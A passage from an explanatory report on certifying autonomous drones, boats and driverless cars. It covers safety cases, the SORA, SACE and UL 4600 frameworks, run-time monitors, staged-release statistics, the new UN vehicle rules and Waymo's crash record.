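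Australian engineers therefore built a compliance framework just for the Triton. Vicino, a reservist who presented the Triton's airworthiness programme at an aerospace congress, considers the result robust but too labour-intensive to repeat for other drones. The engineers worked from first principles, then had to convince commanders, most of whom had no experience with such aircraft. American and Australian authorities also differ on how far it is reasonable to reduce a risk. To reuse the US Navy's decisions, the Australians would have had to know which risks it had accepted and why.

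The effort was meant to protect the aircraft as well as people. Australia will only ever have four Tritons, in a project with a budget of $2.777 billion, so losing one over empty ocean would be serious even if nobody were hurt. SORA's tables would assign little ground risk to the same crash.

Vicino proposes that Australia assess the organisations that design large drones, including their engineers' qualifications and their approach to risk, much as it already does for crewed aircraft. This would save a lot of work on each new model, but the authority would rely more on the designer's judgement, as the FAA did when it let Boeing's employees approve the MCAS safety documents. Assessing organisations this way would therefore work best if the authority still examined the most novel functions itself.

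### When the failure rate matters again

The risk-based approach works best where almost nobody is exposed to the risk. If the delivery drone flies over a closed site, in airspace that other aircraft do not use, it needs only level I. The operator may lose control as often as once in ten hours, and any newcomer can support a claim to meet this limit with 30 hours of flying without losing control.

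As more people come within reach of the drone, the result depends more on the numbers in the tables, some of which come from other sources. Population maps often use census data, and EASA warns that such maps may show commercial and industrial areas as unpopulated even if they are crowded for part of the day. A drone delivering lunch to an office park could therefore get too low a risk class, because the census counts the workers where they live. Authorities can require corrected maps if someone notices the problem.

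The size of the area where a crash could kill people is also an estimate. SORA assumes that every drone descends like a fixed-wing aircraft. EASA explains that this kind of descent covers more ground, which usually makes the estimate more conservative. A hovering drone that drops almost straight down may therefore face stricter requirements than its real risk justifies.

Commenters raised similar doubts when EASA consulted on design rules for high-risk drones. Several called its limits on catastrophic failures, such as one in 100 million at level VI, arbitrary and too strict compared with crewed aviation. EASA replied that the limits follow from SORA's safety targets. The level VI limit is a hundredth of the assumed loss-of-control rate. British regulators got the same ratio by assuming that Concorde had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, but a drone may well have more or fewer.

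A larger problem is that the tables can't show how well the drone copes with a particular place. At the wire-strike rates assumed earlier, a drone making half-hour flights would crash once every 25,000 hours over the new estate and once every 250 hours over the older town. If the two places have similar populations, airspace and mitigations, SORA assigns them the same level. At level III, the drone's crash rate would be one twenty-fifth of the limit over the estate and four times the limit over the town.

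The safety objectives are meant to keep the real rate below the limit. JARUS describes them as the collected experience of many experts. This is a sensible starting point, but the experience comes largely from aircraft with crews. Of the 17 objectives, six concern the crew or human error, and none mentions recognising obstacles in its title. At level III, where a designer's statement can supply much of the design evidence, an applicant could do good work on every objective without anyone measuring how often the drone fails to recognise a wire.

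The failure rate also matters more as a fleet flies more hours, even if the drones never go anywhere new. SORA's target is a rate per hour, and its ground risk table does not depend on how many hours a fleet flies. An operator that exactly met the target and flew 1,000 hours a year would expect one death in a thousand years, while one that flew 20 million would expect 20 deaths every year. If the true rate were ten times the target, the small operator would probably never find out, but the large one would expect 200 deaths in its first year.

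## Can a structured safety argument replace the comparison?

SORA assigns a drone the same assurance level whether it misses one overhead wire in 50 or one in 5,000. A developer who writes a safety case for that drone must show that the drone detects enough wires or explain why it would be safe even if it did not. The developer does not need an older drone for comparison, because most of the evidence can come from the new one.

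A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a boat is safe enough to survey a particular harbour in daylight. Evidence is whatever people can check, such as test results, calculations and maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. If a boat avoids a kayak in 300 tests, the test log is evidence, and the statement that real kayakers behave much like the one in the tests is part of the argument. The writers also record their assumptions and any doubts they could not settle. Engineers call such a doubt a "defeater" because, if true, it would defeat part of the argument. Stroud (2026), of the security company NCC Group, says a case should be understandable as well as convincing.

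### A small case for the survey boat

Suppose AMSA and the owner of the five-metre survey boat agree that being as safe as a crewed vessel means at most one collision with a small craft per 10,000 hours. (The figures in this example are invented.) To show this directly, the boat would have to run for 30,000 hours without a collision, or 15 years at 2,000 hours a year.

The owner can instead argue from three smaller claims:

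1. The boat meets a small craft on a collision course at most once in ten hours.
2. The boat fails to avoid the other craft in at most one of 100 such encounters.
3. When the boat fails, the other craft also fails to get out of the way at most one time in ten.

Multiplying the three gives 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one collision in 10,000 hours.

Each of these claims needs far less testing. A crewed launch could run the same survey lines for 100 hours, and if it had four encounters or fewer, the owner could make the first claim with 95 percent confidence. For the second, a kayaker could cross the boat's path 300 times, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes a pass. The boat would have to avoid the kayak every time. The third claim is the weakest, because the owner may have little evidence for it except the opinions of local skippers. If AMSA rejected it, the owner could instead show that the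 boat fails in at most one of 1,000 encounters, which would take 3,000 passes, or 500 hours.

The owner has replaced 30,000 hours of testing with 150, or 600 if AMSA is strict. The safety argument relies on reasoning in place of the missing hours, so AMSA should examine that reasoning at least as closely as the test results. AMSA should also check the combined confidence level, because if the owner is 95 percent confident in each of three figures, the chance that all three are right could be as low as 85 percent.

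A fuller version of the case would look something like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the harbour includes everything that affects collisions | Charts, traffic counts, a review by local skippers | Swimmers may use the harbour at dawn |
| The list of dangerous situations is complete enough | A study of each decision the boat makes, checked by an outsider | Nobody may have thought of a tow line between two boats |
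| Encounters happen at most once in ten hours | 100 hours on a crewed launch | Curious people may steer towards a boat with nobody aboard |
| The boat fails to avoid at most one craft in 100 | 300 staged passes, plus simulation | The passes took place in summer, when the sun is high |
| Other craft fail to avoid the boat at most one time in ten | Interviews and local accident reports | Kayakers may expect a skipper to have seen them |
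| The boat stays safe in fog, or after a sensor or radio fault | Tests that cause each problem deliberately | A boat that stops may be in the path of a ferry |

Older boats still contribute to this case, because a crewed launch can provide the encounter rate, which depends mostly on the harbour.

A table or diagram of this kind can hide a weakness that several claims share. Suppose the owner measured distances in the staged passes with a faulty rangefinder, then used the same measurements to check the simulator and the boat's stopping distance. The three pieces of evidence would appear to support each other, but all would be wrong for the same reason. A reviewer can look for such a weakness by asking which single mistake would damage the most claims.

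### Finding the claims

The owner in the example came up with the list of claims and could easily have left one out. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), sets out a method for working through the possibilities. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

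The method has eight stages. Developers describe where and how the machine will operate, identify dangerous scenarios, and define what safe operation means in those scenarios. They then divide the resulting requirements among the machine's parts, justify the design, look for new failures that the design introduces, plan for conditions outside the operating domain, and verify the result. Each stage ends with an argument pattern for developers to fill in. Developers often have to return to an earlier stage because of what they find in a later one.

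To find dangerous scenarios, developers take each decision the machine makes and compare the real situation with what the machine has detected. Hawkins and colleagues demonstrate this with an office robot that meets an obstacle. For the survey boat, part of the analysis would be:

| Kayak ahead? | Kayak detected? | Decision | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Usually safe, but the boat may block a channel |
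| Yes | Yes | Continue | Collision caused by a bad decision |
| Yes | No | Continue | Collision caused by a missed detection |
| No | Yes | Stop | A following boat may hit it |

A fixed rule might require the boat to carry a detector with a certain range. The boat could comply and still make a bad decision after detecting the kayak, or stop suddenly in front of another vessel for no reason.

The description of the operating domain also has to be detailed enough. In the York example, listing "walls" is not enough for the office robot, because its laser scanner may not detect translucent ones. Similarly, "small craft" would be too vague for the survey boat if its radar detects aluminium dinghies much better than plastic kayaks. But more detail means more combinations to analyse, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that the analysis can become intractable.

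The machine must also detect when it is leaving its operating domain, which may be hard to measure directly. For example, a drone that can fly in winds below 15 kilometres per hour, with gusts up to 20, might use a simpler limit of 12 to leave a margin for slow or inaccurate sensors. The boat's owner could set a similar limit on visibility and test whether the boat detects fog in time.

Most importantly, the developer has to justify the lists as well as the items on them. A boat could meet every requirement on an incomplete list and still be unsafe, so the York method requires a separate argument that the list of dangerous scenarios is adequate. A builder who follows fixed rules can normally leave that question to whoever wrote the rules.

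Developers using SACE must already have a definition of how safe the machine has to be, which Hawkins and colleagues consider a difficult legal and ethical judgement. They describe a UK Law Commission consultation on whether self-driving cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. All three compare the car with human drivers, so a safety case can still need a human standard even if it needs no evidence from a similar machine.

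### Hundreds of prompts, no pass mark

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision, takes a different approach to finding omissions. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes the first edition, published in 2020, as 281 pages filled mostly with risks and pitfalls for developers to consider, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, called it a list of all the "Did you think of that?" things.

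Each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and a developer can skip prompts that do not matter for a particular machine. The scope of the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Developers are expected to add prompts of their own. The scope also covers infrastructure and support services that affect safety, so the survey boat's owner would have to consider the boat, the satellite positioning service and the people who charge the batteries.

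The prompts are a good way to reuse experience from other machines. A boat developer can learn from a car that misread a shadow without assuming that the car's accident rate applies at sea. However, the first edition concentrated on light road vehicles, and UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) acknowledges that no specific attempt was made to provide extensive prompts for other uses. The third edition added trucking examples, but a boat owner would still have to write most of the prompts about tides, tow lines and swimmers.

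UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Two developers could therefore both conform by arguing properly for their own targets, even if one machine was ten times as dangerous as the other. The standard is useful to a regulator who has already chosen a target, but much less useful as a substitute for choosing one.

The standard also calls for measuring whether the assumptions in the safety case remain true in use, as Edge Case Research (2020) explains. On the survey boat, a simple measure would be the number of close encounters per ten hours. If it rose to three, the owner would know that the first of the three claims had failed, perhaps long before a collision.

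### Getting different tests to support each other

The survey boat's owner cannot test every situation on the water. Suppose that whether the boat detects a kayak depends on ten conditions, such as sun angle, wave height and the kayak's colour, and that each has five possible values, which gives about 9.8 million combinations. A thousand computers could simulate all of them in a week at one minute each, but testing them on the water with a kayaker, at ten minutes a pass, would take 186 years of working day and night.

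Simulation can therefore cover far more conditions than tests with the kayaker, but the owner has to check it against reality. The owner can start by simulating the 300 passes already made on the water. If the simulated boat detects the kayak at 60 metres on average and the real one at 45, the simulator is too optimistic. The averages could also agree while the worst cases differ. If low sun reduced the real detection distance to 20 metres but the simulated distance never fell below 40, the simulator would be misleading on the passes that matter most. As a harder check, the engineers can use the simulator to predict the results of new passes before anyone makes them.

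A simulator that accurately predicts how the boat stops in a current may still be poor for testing detection because it lacks realistic glare. To test detection, the owner could feed recorded camera images into the real software instead of computer-drawn ones. Hawkins and colleagues recommend such "in-the-loop" simulation to keep the data realistic.

In a closed part of the harbour, the owner can test dangerous situations with a dummy kayak. Ordinary survey runs with a safety boat nearby can then reveal things that nobody thought to simulate. Mathematical proof has a more limited use. Engineers can prove that, for every possible input to the model, the control program orders a stop when it receives a report of an object within a set distance, but such a proof cannot show that the camera will report a kayak.

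Audits provide evidence about how the engineers work. An auditor might choose ten faults from the log and check whether engineers fixed each one, tested the fix, and looked for the same mistake elsewhere. Like the FAA's development assurance, an audit doesn't give a failure rate.

These kinds of evidence should not be tallied against each other. If the boat avoids the kayak in 99.9 percent of simulations but hits the dummy twice in 50 passes on the water, the number of simulations should not outweigh the two collisions. The simulator most likely leaves something out, and the owner should find out what before using any simulation results.

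### The law for driverless cars

International vehicle law moved towards safety cases in 2026. On 24 June, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. They must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After approval, they must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance.

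The forum adopted two versions because countries regulate cars in different ways. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority approves a type of vehicle and other participating countries recognise the approval. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries to write into their own law. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that it also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as the United States.

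Sources give different dates for the rules. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, while Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* gives manufacturers a January 2027 deadline for Regulation 185. A regulation of this kind takes effect on the date in its text, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet (United Nations, 2026).

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, reports that Japan's representative explained that the draft rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley made a similar point in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), noting that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. This is sensible for a new technology, since a manufacturer can train software to pass a fixed test, but it also makes the authorities'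 job harder.

Assessors can still run their own tests. According to a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they choose scenarios to suit the vehicle's functions, its operating domain and the claims in its safety case. If a manufacturer claims that its car handles roundabouts in heavy rain, the assessor can test the car in those conditions. Another proposal, from June, would have manufacturers document each simulator's purpose and limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

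Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage of different driving scenarios, interprets Regulation 185 as accepting such coverage, but not miles driven, as evidence. This interpretation seems too strong, because UN News lists real-world trials among the evidence that manufacturers must provide. But Foretellix is right that a large total of easy miles provides little evidence about rare hazards. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* more carefully states that manufacturers must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, because no single method is sufficient.

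The safety target is again a comparison, because an automated vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. A driver who takes one second to react travels 14 metres before braking and needs another 14 to stop, so the car hits the pedestrian. Software that reacts in a fifth of a second could stop in about 17 metres. If that driver counts as competent, an automated car that also took one second to react would meet the standard in this situation, even though it would hit a pedestrian whom faster software would have avoided. Engineers can make this comparison easily because they can measure people's reaction times, but it is much harder to say what a competent driver would have noticed a minute earlier.

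EU law already supplements tests of fully automated vehicles with documents from the manufacturer showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The UN's rules for driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, are more lenient. They accept that these systems may not follow every country's traffic rules and rely on the driver, who stays involved, to compensate, but a fully automated car has no driver to do this.

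The new regulations may not end repeated testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the forum's working group that China's own rules would follow the global text but add more detailed provisions. The forum's experts also plan at least two rounds of amendments to the regulations, with final drafts due by January 2029. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, called the adopted rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

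### Putting a simple guard on complex software

The hardest part of the survey boat's case is the claim that its software will detect and avoid a kayak. The owner can make the case less dependent on that software by adding a run-time monitor, a simpler component that checks a complex one and takes over when the complex one leaves safe limits. The main software still identifies other craft and steers around them. The monitor uses its own short-range scanner and only has to stop the boat if anything solid comes too close ahead. It does not have to distinguish a kayak from a buoy.

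"Too close" depends on how quickly everything happens. Suppose the boat travels at 3 metres per second towards a kayak approaching at 2. The monitor takes one second to confirm that the object is real and half a second to take control, and the boat then needs four seconds to stop:

- During the first 1.5 seconds, the boat travels 4.5 metres.
- While slowing steadily to a stop, it travels another 6 metres.
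- Over the whole 5.5 seconds, the kayak travels 11 metres.
- The owner adds 5 metres as a margin.

The monitor must therefore act when the kayak is 26.5 metres away. If its scanner can detect a kayak only within 20 metres, the owner has to limit the boat to about 2.1 metres per second or fit a scanner with a longer range.

The owner can switch control by routing every motor command through the monitor, which normally passes the main software's commands to the motor. When an object comes within 26.5 metres, the monitor blocks those commands and reverses the motor until the boat stops. It should return control to the main software only after the way has been clear for several seconds, or the boat may lurch back and forth as the kayak drifts across the limit. If the monitor loses power, the motor should stop.

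A person on shore would be a poor replacement. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which drivers took about 35 seconds to regain stable control of an automated car's steering. If a remote operator took that long, the boat would travel 105 metres.

Engineers can certify the monitor largely by ordinary methods because it does very little. They can write a complete specification in a page or two, prove that the program follows it, and calculate how often the electronics will fail. They can also measure how far away the scanner detects the smallest objects that matter. The main software can change every month without invalidating this evidence, as long as the boat's speed and stopping distance stay the same. This would save the owner some of the repeated testing that makes frequent updates expensive.

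Hawkins and colleagues consider defining the limits a monitor should enforce one of the biggest challenges. Stopping at a minimum distance works well for a kayak, but stopping in front of a fast ferry could make a collision more likely. The monitor could be extended to recognise ferries and move the boat aside, but it would then need some of the same complicated decision-making as the software it checks. Like MCAS, a monitor can also cause an accident by acting when it should not.

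The most serious problem arises when the monitor and the main software fail on the same scene. Suppose the main software misses one kayak in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one kayak in 100,000. But if half of the main software's misses happen because low sun blinds the camera, and the monitor uses the same camera, the monitor will miss those kayaks too. Both will then miss about one kayak in 2,000, which is 50 times as many.

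Using a different kind of sensor helps. Glare does not affect radar, for instance, though a low plastic kayak may reflect the radar signal poorly. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest having different teams build the components, or giving each team a different specification, so that the teams are less likely to make the same mistakes. None of these measures guarantees that failures will be independent, because some things are hard to detect. A swimmer's head among waves could escape both a camera and a radar. The owner should therefore test the two together in the worst conditions rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

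### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The best-known failure of a safety case involved an aircraft with a long record. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had prepared its safety case with the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. The 2009 Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct.

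According to the review, a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years undermined the preparation of the safety case. Its writers treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed, and they left many hazards open or unclassified. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

The Nimrod safety case made the same mistake as a regulator who accepts a false comparison, except that it compared the aircraft with its own past. Thirty years without such a fire showed that it was rare, but the aircraft still contained everything needed to start one. The developer of an autonomous boat has no 30-year record, but it may become complacent for other reasons, such as a million clean simulations or investors who expect a launch by summer.

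Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem has a more basic cause than careless work. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, she warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to notice less of the evidence that it is not. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also noted that little research had examined whether safety cases work better than other methods of regulation.

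This is a strong criticism, because the developer normally writes the case, pays for the tests and wants the approval. But it applies to other methods too. Boeing convinced itself, without a safety case, that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds. A written argument at least gives an outsider a specific assumption to challenge, if the writers have stated it honestly. The Ministry of Defence kept using safety cases after the Nimrod disaster, and its guidance calls them best practice, partly because they centre on an assessment of risk.

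### Who looks for the mistakes?

The most direct reply to Leveson is to pay somebody to prove the safety case wrong. The survey boat's owner could give a separate team two weeks and a dummy kayak, and reward them for every collision they cause. They would probably choose a dark kayak, flat water and a low sun. If they couldn't make the boat hit the kayak, that would be better evidence than another 300 passes chosen by the developers. The safety case should record what they tried, so that a reviewer can judge how hard they tried.

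Independent review is the other common reply, but people mean different things by it. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the developer. In Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the assessor's main job is to check that the case is complete and traceable. Experts in the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment, and the company need not publish any of it. This arrangement protects trade secrets and should catch gaps in the documentation, but it is much less likely to catch an assumption that the whole company shares.

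Hawkins and colleagues propose matching the reviewer's independence to the risk, with reviewers from another organisation for the most dangerous systems. This may not be enough, since QinetiQ was a separate company and its review of the Nimrod safety case still failed. A reviewer also needs time, access to the raw test data and permission to reject the safety argument.

Regulators may lack staff with the expertise to judge a safety argument. Australia's accredited surveyors generally could not assess a boat's software, and many small authorities would have the same difficulty with a safety case for a driverless car. The draft UN regulation included competence requirements for approval authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when Switzerland asked whether these applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval, the United Kingdom's representative said they applied only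 to the authority granting it. Countries that only receive approvals would therefore not need their own specialists, but one weak authority could approve a vehicle with a poor safety case for use in many countries.

### Doubt in the argument itself

Even good reviewers will miss some mistakes in a safety argument. Strigini (2023) notes that carefully verified demonstrations of safety are sometimes wrong, even for airliners. Authorities order repairs when dangerous flaws are found after approval, and occasionally a disaster reveals the flaw. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) explains that when operating a system before release cannot provide enough assurance, the rest must come from arguments that may contain errors.

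A small doubt can matter more than the number in the claim. Suppose the survey boat's safety case concludes that it will have one collision in 10,000 hours, and AMSA is 95 percent confident that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, AMSA thinks the boat might have a collision every 100 hours. The expected rate is then

0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 = about 6 collisions in 10,000 hours,

or six times the target. Almost all of that comes from the 5 percent doubt. If the owner improved the boat so that a sound argument would support one collision in 100,000 hours, but AMSA's doubt stayed the same, the expected rate would still be about five in 10,000.

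The owner would do better to reduce the doubt. If the team with the dummy kayak and an outside reviewer raised AMSA's confidence to 99 percent, the expected rate would fall to two in 10,000 hours. An airliner's target of one in a billion hours would require far more confidence than anyone could honestly claim in a new kind of argument. If an error in the argument meant one disaster in 100,000 hours, even a one-in-10,000 chance of error would double the expected rate.

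The owner can also limit the harm if the safety argument is wrong. Slowing the boat from 3 metres per second to 1 would cut its kinetic energy to a ninth, and a soft bow would reduce the harm further. Both measures would protect a kayaker whom the software and the monitor had missed, for whatever reason.

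## Can a limited release build the missing record?

In a staged release of a fleet, a regulator first lets a few machines work where they could hurt few people, collects data, and extends the approval only as far as the data justify. The same idea applies to a single machine, such as a slow survey boat with a soft bow, which can do little harm while its owner learns from every hour it spends in the harbour.

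As with the survey boat's safety case, most of the early risk can come from the chance that the safety argument is wrong. In an example from Strigini (2025), a developer claims a one-in-ten-million chance of a mishap on each mission, but the regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The expected rate is then about one mishap in 1,000 missions.

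Early missions without a mishap remove much of that doubt. A system that failed once in 100 missions would have less than a 1 percent chance of completing 500 without a mishap, so after 500 clean missions the expected mishap rate falls to about one in 135,000. The rate falls less when the regulator can't say how often the system would fail if the argument were wrong, because a system that failed once in 500 missions would complete the trial without a mishap more than a third of the time. In the worst case, the chance of a mishap on the next mission is about one in 13,000.

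### How fast may a fleet grow?

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turn this idea into a rule for expanding a fleet. They ask how much longer a car can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted limit, and call the answer the "confidence horizon". They ask this instead of whether the car meets a long-term target, because no early release could show that.

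The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design faults and so will never cause a mishap. If it does have faults, the assessor makes no assumption about how often it fails. After some amount of clean operation, the chance that the system will complete k times as much again without a mishap is

[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)x]

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived this far. As in other conservative inference, the assessor uses whichever value gives the lowest result. For P = 0.8 and k = 3, the lowest result is 0.90. An assessor who starts out 80 percent confident, and who wants 90 percent confidence in each step, can therefore allow three times as much operation as the fleet has already completed.

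Bishop and colleagues apply this to test cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a month:

| Month | Cars | Clean car-months by the end | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, it can run for another 4.3 months with at most a 10 percent chance of a mishap. The total risk over all the steps is at most the initial 20 percent doubt, because a car with no dangerous faults never has a mishap. But the first month has no earlier driving record to justify it, so its worst-case risk is the full 20 percent. The company has to protect people some other way during that month, for example with a safety driver.

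Bishop and colleagues assume 80 percent confidence that the test cars' accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres, since nobody can expect a car's driving software to be faultless. At that rate, the chance of an accident over 100 car-months, or a million kilometres, is only 1 percent, which is small enough to ignore in a rough calculation. A fleet of thousands would exceed that distance within days.

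The original version suits simpler machines in controlled places, such as a truck in a mine. It might also suit the survey boat if its safety depends mainly on a simple run-time monitor. For a boat used in the same way every year, one clean year would justify the following, at 95 percent confidence:

| Initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further operation allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 weeks |
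| 82% | 1 year |
| 92% | 5 years |
| 95% | 100 years |

The clean year contributed almost nothing to the result in the last row, because the owner began with the 95 percent confidence that the claim requires.

#### More machines, less time

A growing fleet uses up its confidence horizon faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the fleet's total operation grows with the square of time. If an assessor can allow five times the past operation, the total can grow sixfold, which it will do by the time the fleet is √6, or about 2.45, times its current age. After one clean year, the horizon is about 1.45 years, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, quadrupling production after five years cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5. A regulator who controls where the cars drive but not how many there are could lose much of the time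 available to react.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A single test car cannot sample all the regions where a fleet will drive. A developer that updates the software has to show that the new version is at least as safe before counting the old miles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer methods for doing this, including some for cases with little operation after the change.

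A single accident also invalidates the claim, which is reasonable early on but can be unfair later. A car that exactly meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 10 percent chance of having one in its first 10 million. A regulator who sees that accident cannot tell whether the car is unlucky or ten times worse than the target. Ordinary statistics are enough once there are many accidents to count, but Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet cover the period between the first accident and that point.

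### Permits by the mile

California allows driverless cars onto its roads in stages. A company tests with a driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy the cars commercially. Under rules approved in April 2026, it must generally complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It must also give the state's Department of Motor Vehicles a comprehensive description of its safety case.

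The mileage requirement excludes only very bad cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives a human rate of 4.06 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would have about a 13 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without such a crash. At this point, most of the confidence has to come from the safety case.

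Waymo has also had to expand area by area. Until 21 November 2025, its permit in Northern California covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV then enlarged the area, but Waymo also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger service. The commission gave its approval on 14 August 2026, almost nine months later (CPUC, 2026).

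### What 271 million miles show

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, and finds 82 percent fewer crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
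| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports required by federal rules and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human figures because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 percent.

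The overall rate corresponds to about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 at the benchmark rate. If the benchmark is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 percent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. An unsuitable benchmark is a more serious concern, because human rates vary much more between these cities than Waymo's do. Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 66 percent instead of 90 if human drivers there had Phoenix's injury rate.

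For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95 percent, with an interval of roughly 85 to 99 percent. Waymo had only about three such crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Waymo confirms the severity of these crashes from police reports and classifies a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown crashes were serious, Waymo's count would double, but the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

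#### Checks by other people

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real road crashes, then kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this crash rate was 68 percent below the human rate, and the injury crash rate was 81 percent below.

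The IIHS found a crash rate only 35 percent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's 90 percent, because it includes crashes that injured nobody and covers an earlier period. It is still a good reason not to quote one number for every city and every type of crash.

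Insurance claims also support the finding that Waymo's cars are safer. Over 25.3 million miles, they had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. Waymo collaborated on that study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it is less independent than the IIHS's.

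*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it does not rely on the companies' mileage. This approach cannot show how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with the large reductions that Waymo reports at intersections. Waymo's smallest significant reduction in injury crashes, 48 percent, is for rear-end crashes.

Crash counts leave out some harms. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, which it must do to compare its record fairly with police data. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two cars behind it collided without touching it, the crash would not count. The law firm Stewarts mentions an autonomous vehicle that blocked emergency medical services near a mass shooting in Texas, and federal investigations into vehicles that illegally passed stopped school buses. A table of crashes would not include an ambulance delayed by a robotaxi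 either.

### Why the death rate is still unknown

Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison of death rates and does not publish one.

Many versions of the car also contributed to these miles. Waymo pools data from its software and hardware releases because splitting it would leave too little for each. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Even if a single version introduced in January had driven all of those, it would have driven only about 100 million miles. Cars no safer than the average American driver would have about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a death.

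Pooling is a reasonable way to judge whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far. The pooled data are weaker evidence that the next release will be safe, and Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether to deploy it.
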